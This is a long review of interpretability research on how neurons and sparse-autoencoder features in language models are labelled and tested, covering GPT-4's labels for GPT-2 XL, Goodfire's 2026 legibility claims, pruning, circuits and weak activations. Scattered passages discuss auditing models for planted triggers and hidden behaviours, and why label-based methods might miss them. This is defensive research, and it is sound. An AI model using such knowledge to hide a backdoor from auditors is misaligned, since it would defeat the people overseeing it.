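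Other researchers have tied a neuron's meaning to its effect on the output. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied "next-token neurons" in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia. Each of these neurons has output weights that closely match one particular token, so when it fires, that token becomes more likely to come next. The weights are fixed once training ends, so they don't depend on the corpus used to study the neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also look at what neurons contribute to the output. They list labels that change with the dataset as one reason researchers had moved away from neurons.

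Neo and colleagues still needed a corpus to find out when their neurons fire. They used the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets of code, books, academic writing and other text, and they argue that its variety may help them avoid the illusion. In all 50 cases they checked, the top prompts came from at least two of the smaller datasets, most often four, which is good evidence that no single source filled the lists. Neo and colleagues accept that the illusion could return if a neuron fired most strongly in only one kind of text, and they did not study how their neurons behave at lower activations.

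Even with a varied corpus, a feature's label can depend on luck. *Circuit Insights* (2025) observes that when a feature responds to several kinds of input, its label largely depends on which kind happens to appear among the top examples. It proposes sampling from the feature's whole range and grouping the examples by the computation that led to each activation.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar random-direction control on current language models. They trained SAEs while holding part of each one at or near its random starting values. In one version, each feature's direction was random and fixed. On a test of how well labels predict when features fire, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. This control is less strict than the one in BERT, because the rest of each SAE still learned from real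 activations and could adjust when its features fired. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also cites a task requiring precise control of a model's behaviour, on which fully trained SAEs did markedly better. Still, a high label score is weak evidence that training has found the right directions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem when the language model has random weights.

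Oikarinen and colleagues advise researchers to test a label on data they didn't use to write it. For neuron 221, testing on more Quora questions would not have been enough, because the top sentences would probably still have been about songs. The test has to use a different kind of text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that even this test can show only that a label is limited to one corpus, not whether the model uses the direction at all.

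The question of which texts to test came up again in November 2026, after Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that most neurons in a recent language model have one main role and that short descriptions can capture it. Four days later, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters, replied that the strength of such a result depends on the prompts and documents behind it. The post offers no experiment but lists kinds of text on which the writer would like to see the methods tested: patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, strings that provoke strange behaviour, the system prompts and written principles that developers give their models, and malicious prompts. An auditor has good reason to want the same tests, because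 a planted trigger may be a string that never occurs in an ordinary corpus. A neuron that responds to the trigger could then have coherent top examples that don't include it.

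## GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL

The annotators in the BERT study read top sentences themselves, which people can do for a few dozen neurons but not for hundreds of thousands. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total. Each label also received a score, and about 1,700 scored very well. When other researchers tested 300 of these later that year, they found that the labels covered about half of what made the neurons fire.

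### From five texts to a score

In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) first ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they picked only the five excerpts with the highest activations, or one in 12,000. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and used them to write a short label such as "days of the week".

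GPT-4 then read the label and some new excerpts, without the real activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. Bills and colleagues call this simulation. The label's score is the correlation between the simulated and the real activations:

score = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²]

Here aₜ is the real activation on token t, sₜ is the simulated one, ā and s̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all excerpts. The score is 1 if the simulated values rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and near 0 if the label doesn't help predict the real values.

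Most published scores come from ten excerpts, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives two reasons for using strong examples: GPT-4 wrote better labels from them than from random texts, and random texts often contain nothing that makes the neuron fire. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens. Five random excerpts hold 320 tokens, so the feature has only about a 3% chance of firing anywhere in them. If it doesn't fire, the real activations are all the same and the correlation is undefined.

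Most labels scored poorly, despite some strong examples. The average score was 0.147 in layer 10 and 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons that Chen (2026) drew from OpenAI's data for *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. The 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. Lee and colleagues tried four other ways of presenting the excerpts to GPT-4, but the average score for random neurons stayed at about 0.12, so the prompt format probably did not cause the low scores.

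### The limits that OpenAI's researchers described

OpenAI claimed only that labels scoring at least 0.8 account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior" "according to GPT-4". Its researchers also warned that some neurons respond to many distinct concepts, or to concepts that people have no words for. The labels describe how a neuron's activation correlates with text, so even a high-scoring label could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. They also don't describe how a neuron affects the rest of the network. A neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

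*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) reports that Bills and colleagues knew their mix of excerpts favoured labels that are too broad. Few of the ten excerpts are likely to show that such a label is wrong. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, first noticed that the labels were "overly broad".

The researchers also asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, ran these through GPT-2 XL and had GPT-4 revise the label in light of the activations. This raised the scores. Besides top examples, the data they released for each neuron include random samples from several parts of its activation range and a sample drawn from all texts, according to the description of the release on the software index Ecosyste.ms. Anyone could therefore check a label against the neuron's weaker activations.

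### Testing 300 of the best labels

Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels scored at least 0.8. To measure the hit rate, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. To measure label coverage, they searched a large corpus for tokens that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label described them.

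The hit rate, which they call precision, averaged 0.64. Label coverage, which they call recall, averaged 0.50. So the neurons stayed silent on about a third of the examples that fitted their labels, and about half of the examples on which they fired did not fit. Huang and colleagues combine the two measures into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hit rate × label coverage / (hit rate + label coverage)

GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.56. Pairing the labels with random neurons gave an average of zero, so they do contain information about their own neurons.

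The neuron labelled "days of the week" shows how one mistake can lower both measures. It also fired on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and the days it missed did not follow "on". It seems to respond to a grammatical pattern that days of the week often fit. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly on words for large changes. Huang and colleagues examined 100 labels with gaps in coverage and found at least six whose neuron also fired on the opposite of the labelled concept. More often, the neuron fired on something coherent but unrelated to the label.

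Some of the difficulty comes from vague wording. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's release contain the phrase "related to". Another label reads "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. The hit rate of such a label depends on what the tester counts as related.

The test is also stricter than OpenAI's claim, which was only that the labels described strong activations. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so a label could fit a neuron's top activations and still do badly because the neuron fires weakly on many unrelated words. But someone who reads "days of the week" beside a neuron is likely to assume that the label applies whenever the neuron fires, and it is wrong about half the time.

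Within the sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score, so a label scoring 0.95 was no more reliable than one scoring 0.82. The sample included only neurons that scored at least 0.8, so the score may still be informative across its whole range.

People who check labels against displayed activations may also be too generous. Five authors on Lee and colleagues' paper rated GPT-4's labels while looking at the neurons' activations in OpenAI's online viewer. Their ratings averaged 4.4 out of 5, for neurons drawn from those that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. New labels from the same prompt, for neurons chosen in the same way, averaged only 0.23 when scored by simulation, although using GPT-3.5 as the simulator may account for part of that gap.

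### How a wrong label gets a high score

Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If a test uses the two years equally often, the neuron fires on only 50% of the examples. In OpenAI's scoring, the top five excerpts all contain "2000", so the simulation gets them right. The mistake shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts.

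Suppose "2001" occurs in a share n of all excerpts. One random excerpt lacks it with probability 1 − n, and all five lack it with probability (1 − n)⁵. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n when n is small.

| Share of excerpts containing the wrongly included string | Chance of meeting it in five random excerpts | Random excerpts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
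| 10% | 41% | 7 |
| 1% | 4.9% | about 70 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | about 690 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | about 6,900 |

This calculation leaves out the top excerpts, which could also contain the string. Texts that mention 2000 often also mention 2001, so the real chance of catching the mistake in this example would be higher. The chance would stay low for words that rarely occur in the same text.

Even if the string turns up, it may not lower the score by much. Suppose the ten excerpts contain 640 tokens, and the neuron fires at full strength on five tokens and not at all on the rest. If the simulation predicts those five correctly but also wrongly predicts full strength on one "2001", the score falls from 1 to 0.91. Three such mistakes would bring it below 0.8.

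Weak activations that the label leaves out affect the score even less. If the simulation is right about the five strong activations but misses a sixth activation at 30% of full strength, the score is 0.99. Huang and colleagues would count this as one missed firing out of six.

Because the scoring mixes top and random excerpts, a simulation also earns credit for telling the two kinds apart. Chen tested a rule that ignores the label and predicts 1 for every token in the top five excerpts and 0 for every token in the random ones. It averaged 0.227 on the 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 was not shown which excerpts were which, so it did not use this shortcut. But a label that gives only the general subject of the top excerpts could raise the score in the same way, without identifying the tokens that matter. Chen also found that a newer model's simulations averaged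 0.197 with the real labels and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so the labels do contribute to the score. Newer scoring methods, which mostly use simpler yes-or-no questions, also have shortcuts.

Bills and colleagues also searched for high-scoring directions, hoping to find units with clearer meanings than neurons. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 label and simulate it, adjusted the direction to increase its correlation with the simulated values, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, nearly five times the average for neurons in that layer. The search may have found better units, but it could also raise the score without raising the hit rate, because the score barely drops when a label is too broad. In BERT, even unadjusted random directions had top sentences as coherent as those of neurons. A separate test of hit rate, like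 Huang and colleagues' test, would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Swapping the activations of labelled neurons

Bills and colleagues also proposed a score based on the model's output. They replace a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and compare GPT-2 XL's output with the original. The label scores 1 if the output does not change, and 0 if the simulated values do no better than fixing the neuron at its average. Atkinson and Feucht call this the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Because the test measures only how well the simulation can stand in for the neuron, the label of a neuron that hardly affects the output can still score 1.

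Huang and colleagues tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's answers. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The capital of Canada is" and replaced the activations of some neurons with those from the same prompt about another country. If these neurons encode which country the prompt is about, the model should name the other country's capital. They used tasks of this kind for a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and places, which cover about 80,000 of the labels. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts, and GPT-2 XL completed all the original prompts correctly.

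The researchers replaced between 1% and 100% of the neurons and compared three ways of choosing them: by GPT-4's labels and scores, at random, and by measuring which neurons fired on the relevant words but little on others. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as random neurons did. Labels for numbers did better than random choice but much worse than measurement.

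The test could detect an effect when neurons were chosen by their measured activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. Huang and colleagues chose these neurons using the test prompts, an advantage GPT-4's labels did not have. Even so, a researcher who used the labels to decide which neurons to edit would have done little better than by choosing at random. On this evidence, an auditor who switched off every neuron labelled "deception" would have little reason to expect a more honest model.

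Twenty per cent of a layer is still 1,280 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. In the middle and later layers, they saw effects only when they replaced neurons in several consecutive layers together.

### Combining neurons

These results suggest that GPT-2 XL spreads each concept over many neurons. For further evidence, Huang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of several neurons' activations, to detect whether a label fits a piece of text. For each label, they compared the neurons whose labels were closest to it in meaning with neurons chosen at random from a layer.

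| Neurons the probe reads | F1 with related neurons | F1 with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Choosing by label helps a lot with one neuron but adds only 0.04 with 16, and 16 random neurons do better than the one neuron that GPT-4 gave the label to. Information about a concept is therefore probably spread across many neurons, since 16 random neurons out of 6,400 would rarely include any of a few specialised ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gap also narrows because the most relevant neurons are already among the first few.

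However, the chance level for F1 depends on what share of the test examples fit the label. If half do, a probe that always answers "yes" scores 0.67, so the 0.69 is weak evidence by itself that random neurons carry much information about a concept. The swapping experiments are better evidence that the information is spread out, because the model's answers changed when many neurons changed together. Huang and colleagues conclude that single neurons may be the wrong units for explaining a language model. Goodfire's researchers disputed this in 2026 after studying a newer model with better tools.

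## Goodfire's 2026 case that single neurons are legible

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata reversed a conclusion he had helped make famous. Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, had started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the best-known examples of tangled neurons. With better tools, he writes, people can understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, an auditor could read a model's neurons without first training an SAE, and a label on a single neuron would deserve much more trust than the evidence from BERT and GPT-2 XL supports.

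### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years it was the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that seems to detect several unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. The journalist 高 (2026) describes Cammarata's reasoning in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Pointed fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat also excite the neuron, while round shapes push its activation below zero.

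Researchers originally studied the neuron through images synthesised to maximise its activation. Because InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, these images tended to contain whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata's newer method keeps the synthesised image closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and he also looks at what makes the neuron's activation most negative.

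By Cammarata's own account, a winner-take-all summary caused the famous mistake. His correction uses more of the neuron's range, but the two ends are still extremes. "V shape" is also a much broader label than "cat face". It covers more of the images that excite the neuron, but may also fit many that don't.

The second example is a circuit, a group of connected units that perform a task together. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer, and this became the original illustration of superposition. They supposed that the network was storing the car among unrelated neurons for later layers to read back out. Cammarata now reports that no later layer reads that combination, and that this is the only such circuit he has seen. According to 高, Cammarata's team traced the signal, switched off parts of the circuit, and concluded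 that the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. This is better evidence than synthesised images because it includes interventions.

Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, adding later architectural improvements that others had designed to help deep layers learn. He finds 99–100% of the new version's last-layer neurons easy to interpret. The network stayed broadly legible when he varied its size by a factor of 300. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars.

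This comparison is good evidence that architecture affects legibility, since size and data did not change. The 99% figure is harder to interpret. Random directions in BERT also looked meaningful, so a high rate of "interpretable" judgements is informative only if random directions in the same layer score much lower.

### How a neuron comes to mean several things

Cammarata replaces superposition with what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and during training comes to detect related ones, each of which can lead to more. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron was an arbitrary mixture, as it could well be under the superposition hypothesis.

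Cammarata tested the two explanations against each other by cutting one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten neurons were legible, and each responded to a wider range of features. One of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This counts against the idea that networks start packing unrelated things together whenever they run out of neurons. But superposition works best for concepts that are rarely present at once, and most photographs are full of curves, so even a believer in superposition would least expect it in an early layer.

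Recursive generalization could also become too easy to apply, because with enough steps a person can connect almost any two concepts. 高 gives the example of a neuron that begins with rapeseed flowers, extends to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends up at broccoli. Cammarata's best answer is that he has watched neurons grow during training, and that even the least legible ones he could find in the original InceptionV1 were spreading into neighbouring concepts. In a stricter test, people would predict a neuron's next offshoot before it appears.

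Even if single neurons are legible, their top examples can be incomplete. If a neuron fires most strongly on "diy" and less strongly on "do it yourself", its top examples may never show the second phrase. Cammarata describes similar cases, in which a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and people related to him, and a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

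His figures for language models depend on how many of these weak activations are counted. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and most neurons have both. He puts the share of interpretable neurons in the 2023 OpenAI project at about 1.7% by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models, tools and criteria, so the neurons alone do not explain the higher share.

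### Three tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

On 10 November 2026, Tigges and colleagues published more systematic evidence, all from the open language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers' neurons sit in small separate networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A shared expert also processes every token. The activation of a neuron in this kind of network is a product:

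a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Both g and u are weighted sums of the numbers entering the layer. When g is large and positive, the gate is open and the neuron passes on u. The neuron has two poles because u can be positive or negative. When g is negative, SiLU(g) lies between about −0.28 and 0, so the neuron is nearly off.

The researchers first tested pruning by setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass through the model. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also report that neurons have most of their influence on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If that holds generally, it is the best available defence of looking at strong activations, because most of the others have little effect on the model.

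Next, Goodfire examined how many functions a neuron has. For each context, they traced which earlier neurons drove the neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal effect than the rest. Grouping cases this way avoids a weakness of labels based on top examples, since two texts that look unrelated may use a neuron in the same way. The grouping can still understate rare modes, which may be what an auditor is looking for. For example, one neuron mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

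In the third test, AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a short description of it. A separate model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. The descriptions also guided a simulation of the neuron's activation on each token. Switching a neuron off damages the original model's predictions, and putting in the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

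These tests include inputs that don't activate the neuron, but random text is an easy comparison because it rarely contains anything close to the label. A harder comparison would use near misses, such as the names after "on" that exposed the flaw in the "days of the week" label. Weak activations get little attention. The 73% applies only to high activations, and Tigges and colleagues find that they can describe strong activations more precisely than weak ones. The record-breaking texts are also evidence about the strongest activations.

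Because of the base-rate effect, even 95% accuracy doesn't determine a label's hit rate, the share of its predicted firings that actually occur. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are right for 95% of those passages and 95% of the others, the hit rate is under 2%. If nearly all the errors were missed firings instead, the hit rate could be excellent.

### Circuits of a hundred or so neurons

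Another group, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), had already tested whether neurons are good units for explaining a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributed to that preference, kept the neurons that contributed most, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

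Write m for the model's preference for the correct verb, C for the circuit and ∅ for the model with every neuron under study fixed at its average. Then

faithfulness = (m(C only) − m(∅)) / (m(whole model) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(all but C) − m(∅)) / (m(whole model) − m(∅))

Neurons left out are fixed at their average activation. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the model's full preference by itself, and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because the neurons outside it reproduce none of that preference. Suppose the preference is 5 in the whole model and 0 with every neuron fixed at its average. If it is 4.8 with only the circuit and 0.2 without it, faithfulness is 0.96 and completeness is 0.04.

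About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the outputs of a block of neurons, which mix the neurons' activations together. Circuits built from the activations themselves were about 100 times smaller. This fits the suspicion that the outputs studied in BERT were poor units.

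The method ranks neurons by contribution, so it also avoids treating the largest activation as the most important. Verb agreement is a narrow task with templated sentences, but Arora and colleagues also tested the model on naming the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons that the model used to get from the city to the state, and changing them changed the answer.

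Some circuits may be smaller still. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which six neurons, plus four that are always on, largely preserve a prediction when all the others in the same six layers are removed. The median KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities moved, was 0.053, where 0 means no change. Many other prompts have no such explanation so far.

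Shone and Dunlap tested neurons by what each one adds to the output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and an automated label based on them does not mention John. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons make more sense than their labels do. An auditor who relies on ordinary labels may therefore miss what a legible neuron does.

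### From one winner to hundreds

None of these results supports keeping only the top neuron. For each token, the pruning experiment kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts. In a model with 40 such layers, that would be 12,800 neurons per token. The experiment left the shared expert unpruned. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together would reduce this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

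The same post reports how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
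| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The post's title is stronger than its evidence supports, because the number of neurons a model needs has no bearing on whether each one is legible. A fixed percentage is also a slightly stricter limit for larger models, which usually start with a lower loss. But the counts do affect the auditor's workload. An auditor could read the verb circuit's 200 neurons to answer one question, but 286,000 neurons per token are far too many to read, however clear each one is.

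inneratom-ai also found a reason to be careful with experts. A router may send an expert only similar tokens, in which case each neuron's strongest examples will look alike whatever the neuron does. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The post does not test this on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

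A low average loss is also weak evidence about rare behaviour. Suppose a model's average loss is 2, so that a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. If pruning destroyed a behaviour that affects one token in 10,000, and raised the loss on those tokens by 10, the average would rise by only 0.001, or 0.05%. Pruning would not necessarily destroy such a behaviour, since it would keep a neuron that fires strongly on a planted trigger. The risk is greater for behaviour that depends on many weak activations together. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning by putting back one class of activations, which suggests that their simple cut-off had removed some that mattered.

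### What would settle the dispute

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because one can know what each neuron responds to and still understand very little of what the neurons compute together. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question.

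Other researchers still start from the opposite premise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, treat neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in ways that depend on context. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which describes a model built so that few neurons are active at once, partly supports both views. A language model labelled each of 100 neurons from the contexts that activated it most, then used the label to sort ten texts on which the neuron fired from ten on which it was silent. The score was 0.866, 43% better than for an ordinary dense model with the same loss. This implies that the dense model scored about 0.61, where guessing gives 0.50. Architecture clearly matters, as Cammarata argues, but simple labels for ordinary neurons did badly even though the test favoured strong activations.

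inneratom-ai has promised a labelling study of the 90% claim. To be decisive, it would have to fix the labels in advance and test them on weak and middling activations as well as strong ones, on near misses as well as random text, and on unfamiliar kinds of text. It would also need labels for random directions, made with the same effort. If the neurons' labels held up and those for random directions did not, Cammarata would be right about neurons. If they failed outside the strongest few per cent, the result would turn on whether those weaker activations change what the model does, which interventions can measure.

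*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. As detectors of harmful text, neurons usually beat keyword search but did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Auditors still need a direct test of Goodfire's pruning result. Researchers could plant a rare behaviour in a model, keep only the strongest 8% of activations, and check whether the behaviour survives. An auditor who does not know the trigger would then try to find the behaviour from the labels of the remaining neurons. testingthewaters proposes that any such explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

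## Sparse autoencoder features beyond their top examples

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers found most single neurons too hard to label. Their features do seem easier to interpret. Templeton and colleagues compared random features from Claude 3 Sonnet with random neurons from the preceding layer and found that the features' labels fitted the texts that activated them significantly better. But people still tend to label a feature from its top examples, which don't show what else activates it or which texts fit the label without activating it.

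### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge. It also activates more weakly on related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments.

To measure this change, they sampled about 1,000 texts on which the feature fired, at strengths from across its range. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, then scored how well the feature's description fitted each text.

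| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole text |
| 1 | It is vaguely related, or relates only to a distant part of the text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the words on which the feature fired, or relates to the words nearby |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the words on which the feature fired |

This in effect measures label coverage at each level of activation, with partial credit for near misses. The strongest activations all fitted the description very well, and the scores fell as the activation weakened. The same was true of the features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because they were easy to describe, so a typical feature may score lower.

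They offer several explanations. A weak activation might mean that the model represents the bridge as less likely to be relevant, or that the text concerns something related to it. Weak firings would then carry information, and the label would be only slightly too narrow. But the SAE may have failed to separate neighbouring concepts, or overlapping directions may make the feature fire when it shouldn't, in which case many weak firings are noise. An auditor can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone. At least some weak firings do have an understandable connection to the label. For example, the transit feature, which responds strongly to trains, tunnels and bridges, fires weakly on assembly instructions about which through-hole to use for a part.

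Templeton and colleagues also fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Because this is an intervention, it is good evidence that the feature can affect the output in a way that matches its name. But it is poor evidence of what a weak firing does, since ten times the maximum is even further from an ordinary firing than the top examples are. The researchers typically had to go beyond the observed range to get interesting results, perhaps because they changed only one feature, while related features usually fire together.

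### The dispute over weak firings

Critics soon objected that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" describes only the feature's strongest firings. One concluded from the published graph that the median firing scored 0, meaning that a typical text on which the feature fired had nothing to do with the bridge.

The critic also objected to how the examples were presented. Besides top examples, Templeton and colleagues published random samples from bands spaced evenly between zero and each feature's maximum activation. Every band gets the same amount of space, even though a band near the top may contain a handful of firings and one near the bottom many thousands. The critic wanted each band labeled with its share of the feature's firings.

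Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, as follows.

| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Firings | Share that fit the label |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 3 | 100% |
| 60–80% | 7 | 100% |
| 40–60% | 20 | 90% |
| 20–40% | 70 | 50% |
| 0–20% | 900 | 10% |

The label fits 153 of the 1,000 firings, or 15%. A reader of only the top examples would conclude that it always fits, and one who gave each band equal weight would conclude that it fits 70% of the time. If an auditor ignored all firings below 40% of the maximum, the label would fit 28 of the remaining 30. But those 28 are only 18% of the firings that fit the label, so the auditor would have discarded most of the relevant texts.

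Another SAE researcher agreed that naming a feature after its maximum is a mistake, but argued that counting every firing equally is also misleading. Removing weak activations harms a model's predictions, but less than removing strong ones does. The researcher proposed weighting each firing by its activation. In the invented example, this raises the share that fits from 15% to 28%. The weakest band still supplies 70% of the total activation because it contains so many firings.

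Templeton and colleagues had made a similar defence. They do not expect very weak activations to mean much, and they had seen that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make a feature fit its label better without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. But a low average error could hide the loss of something rare, as could the low average loss in Goodfire's pruning test. Also, a single strong firing probably matters more than a single weak one, but 900 weak firings together may matter more than three strong ones.

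The reply also gave an example in which weak activations matter. Suppose a later feature adds a bridge feature and a positive-sentiment feature. Someone who knows only what strong bridge activations mean could not explain what happens when both inputs are weak. And if a feature has other uses at low activations, switching it off removes those too.

Activation strength is a poor guide to which features most affect a model's answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. When they switched features off one at a time, the five with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers basketball team. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, and the California feature ranked 97th. Only three of the ten most active features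 were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, so the gap between activation and effect may usually be smaller.

### An Arabic-script feature across its range

The year before, Bricken and colleagues had measured several features of a one-layer language model across their whole range of activation. They avoided relying on top examples because they had found that many neurons seem to have one meaning at their highest activations but have several at lower ones.

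One of their features responds to Arabic script, which is easy to check because a program can recognise the characters. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% above an activation of 5, so a person who read only the strongest firings would overestimate how well the label fits. But even the weakest firings were about 190 times as likely to be in Arabic script as a random token. Weighted by activation, most of the feature's activity came from Arabic script, so the defence of strong activations holds up well for this feature.

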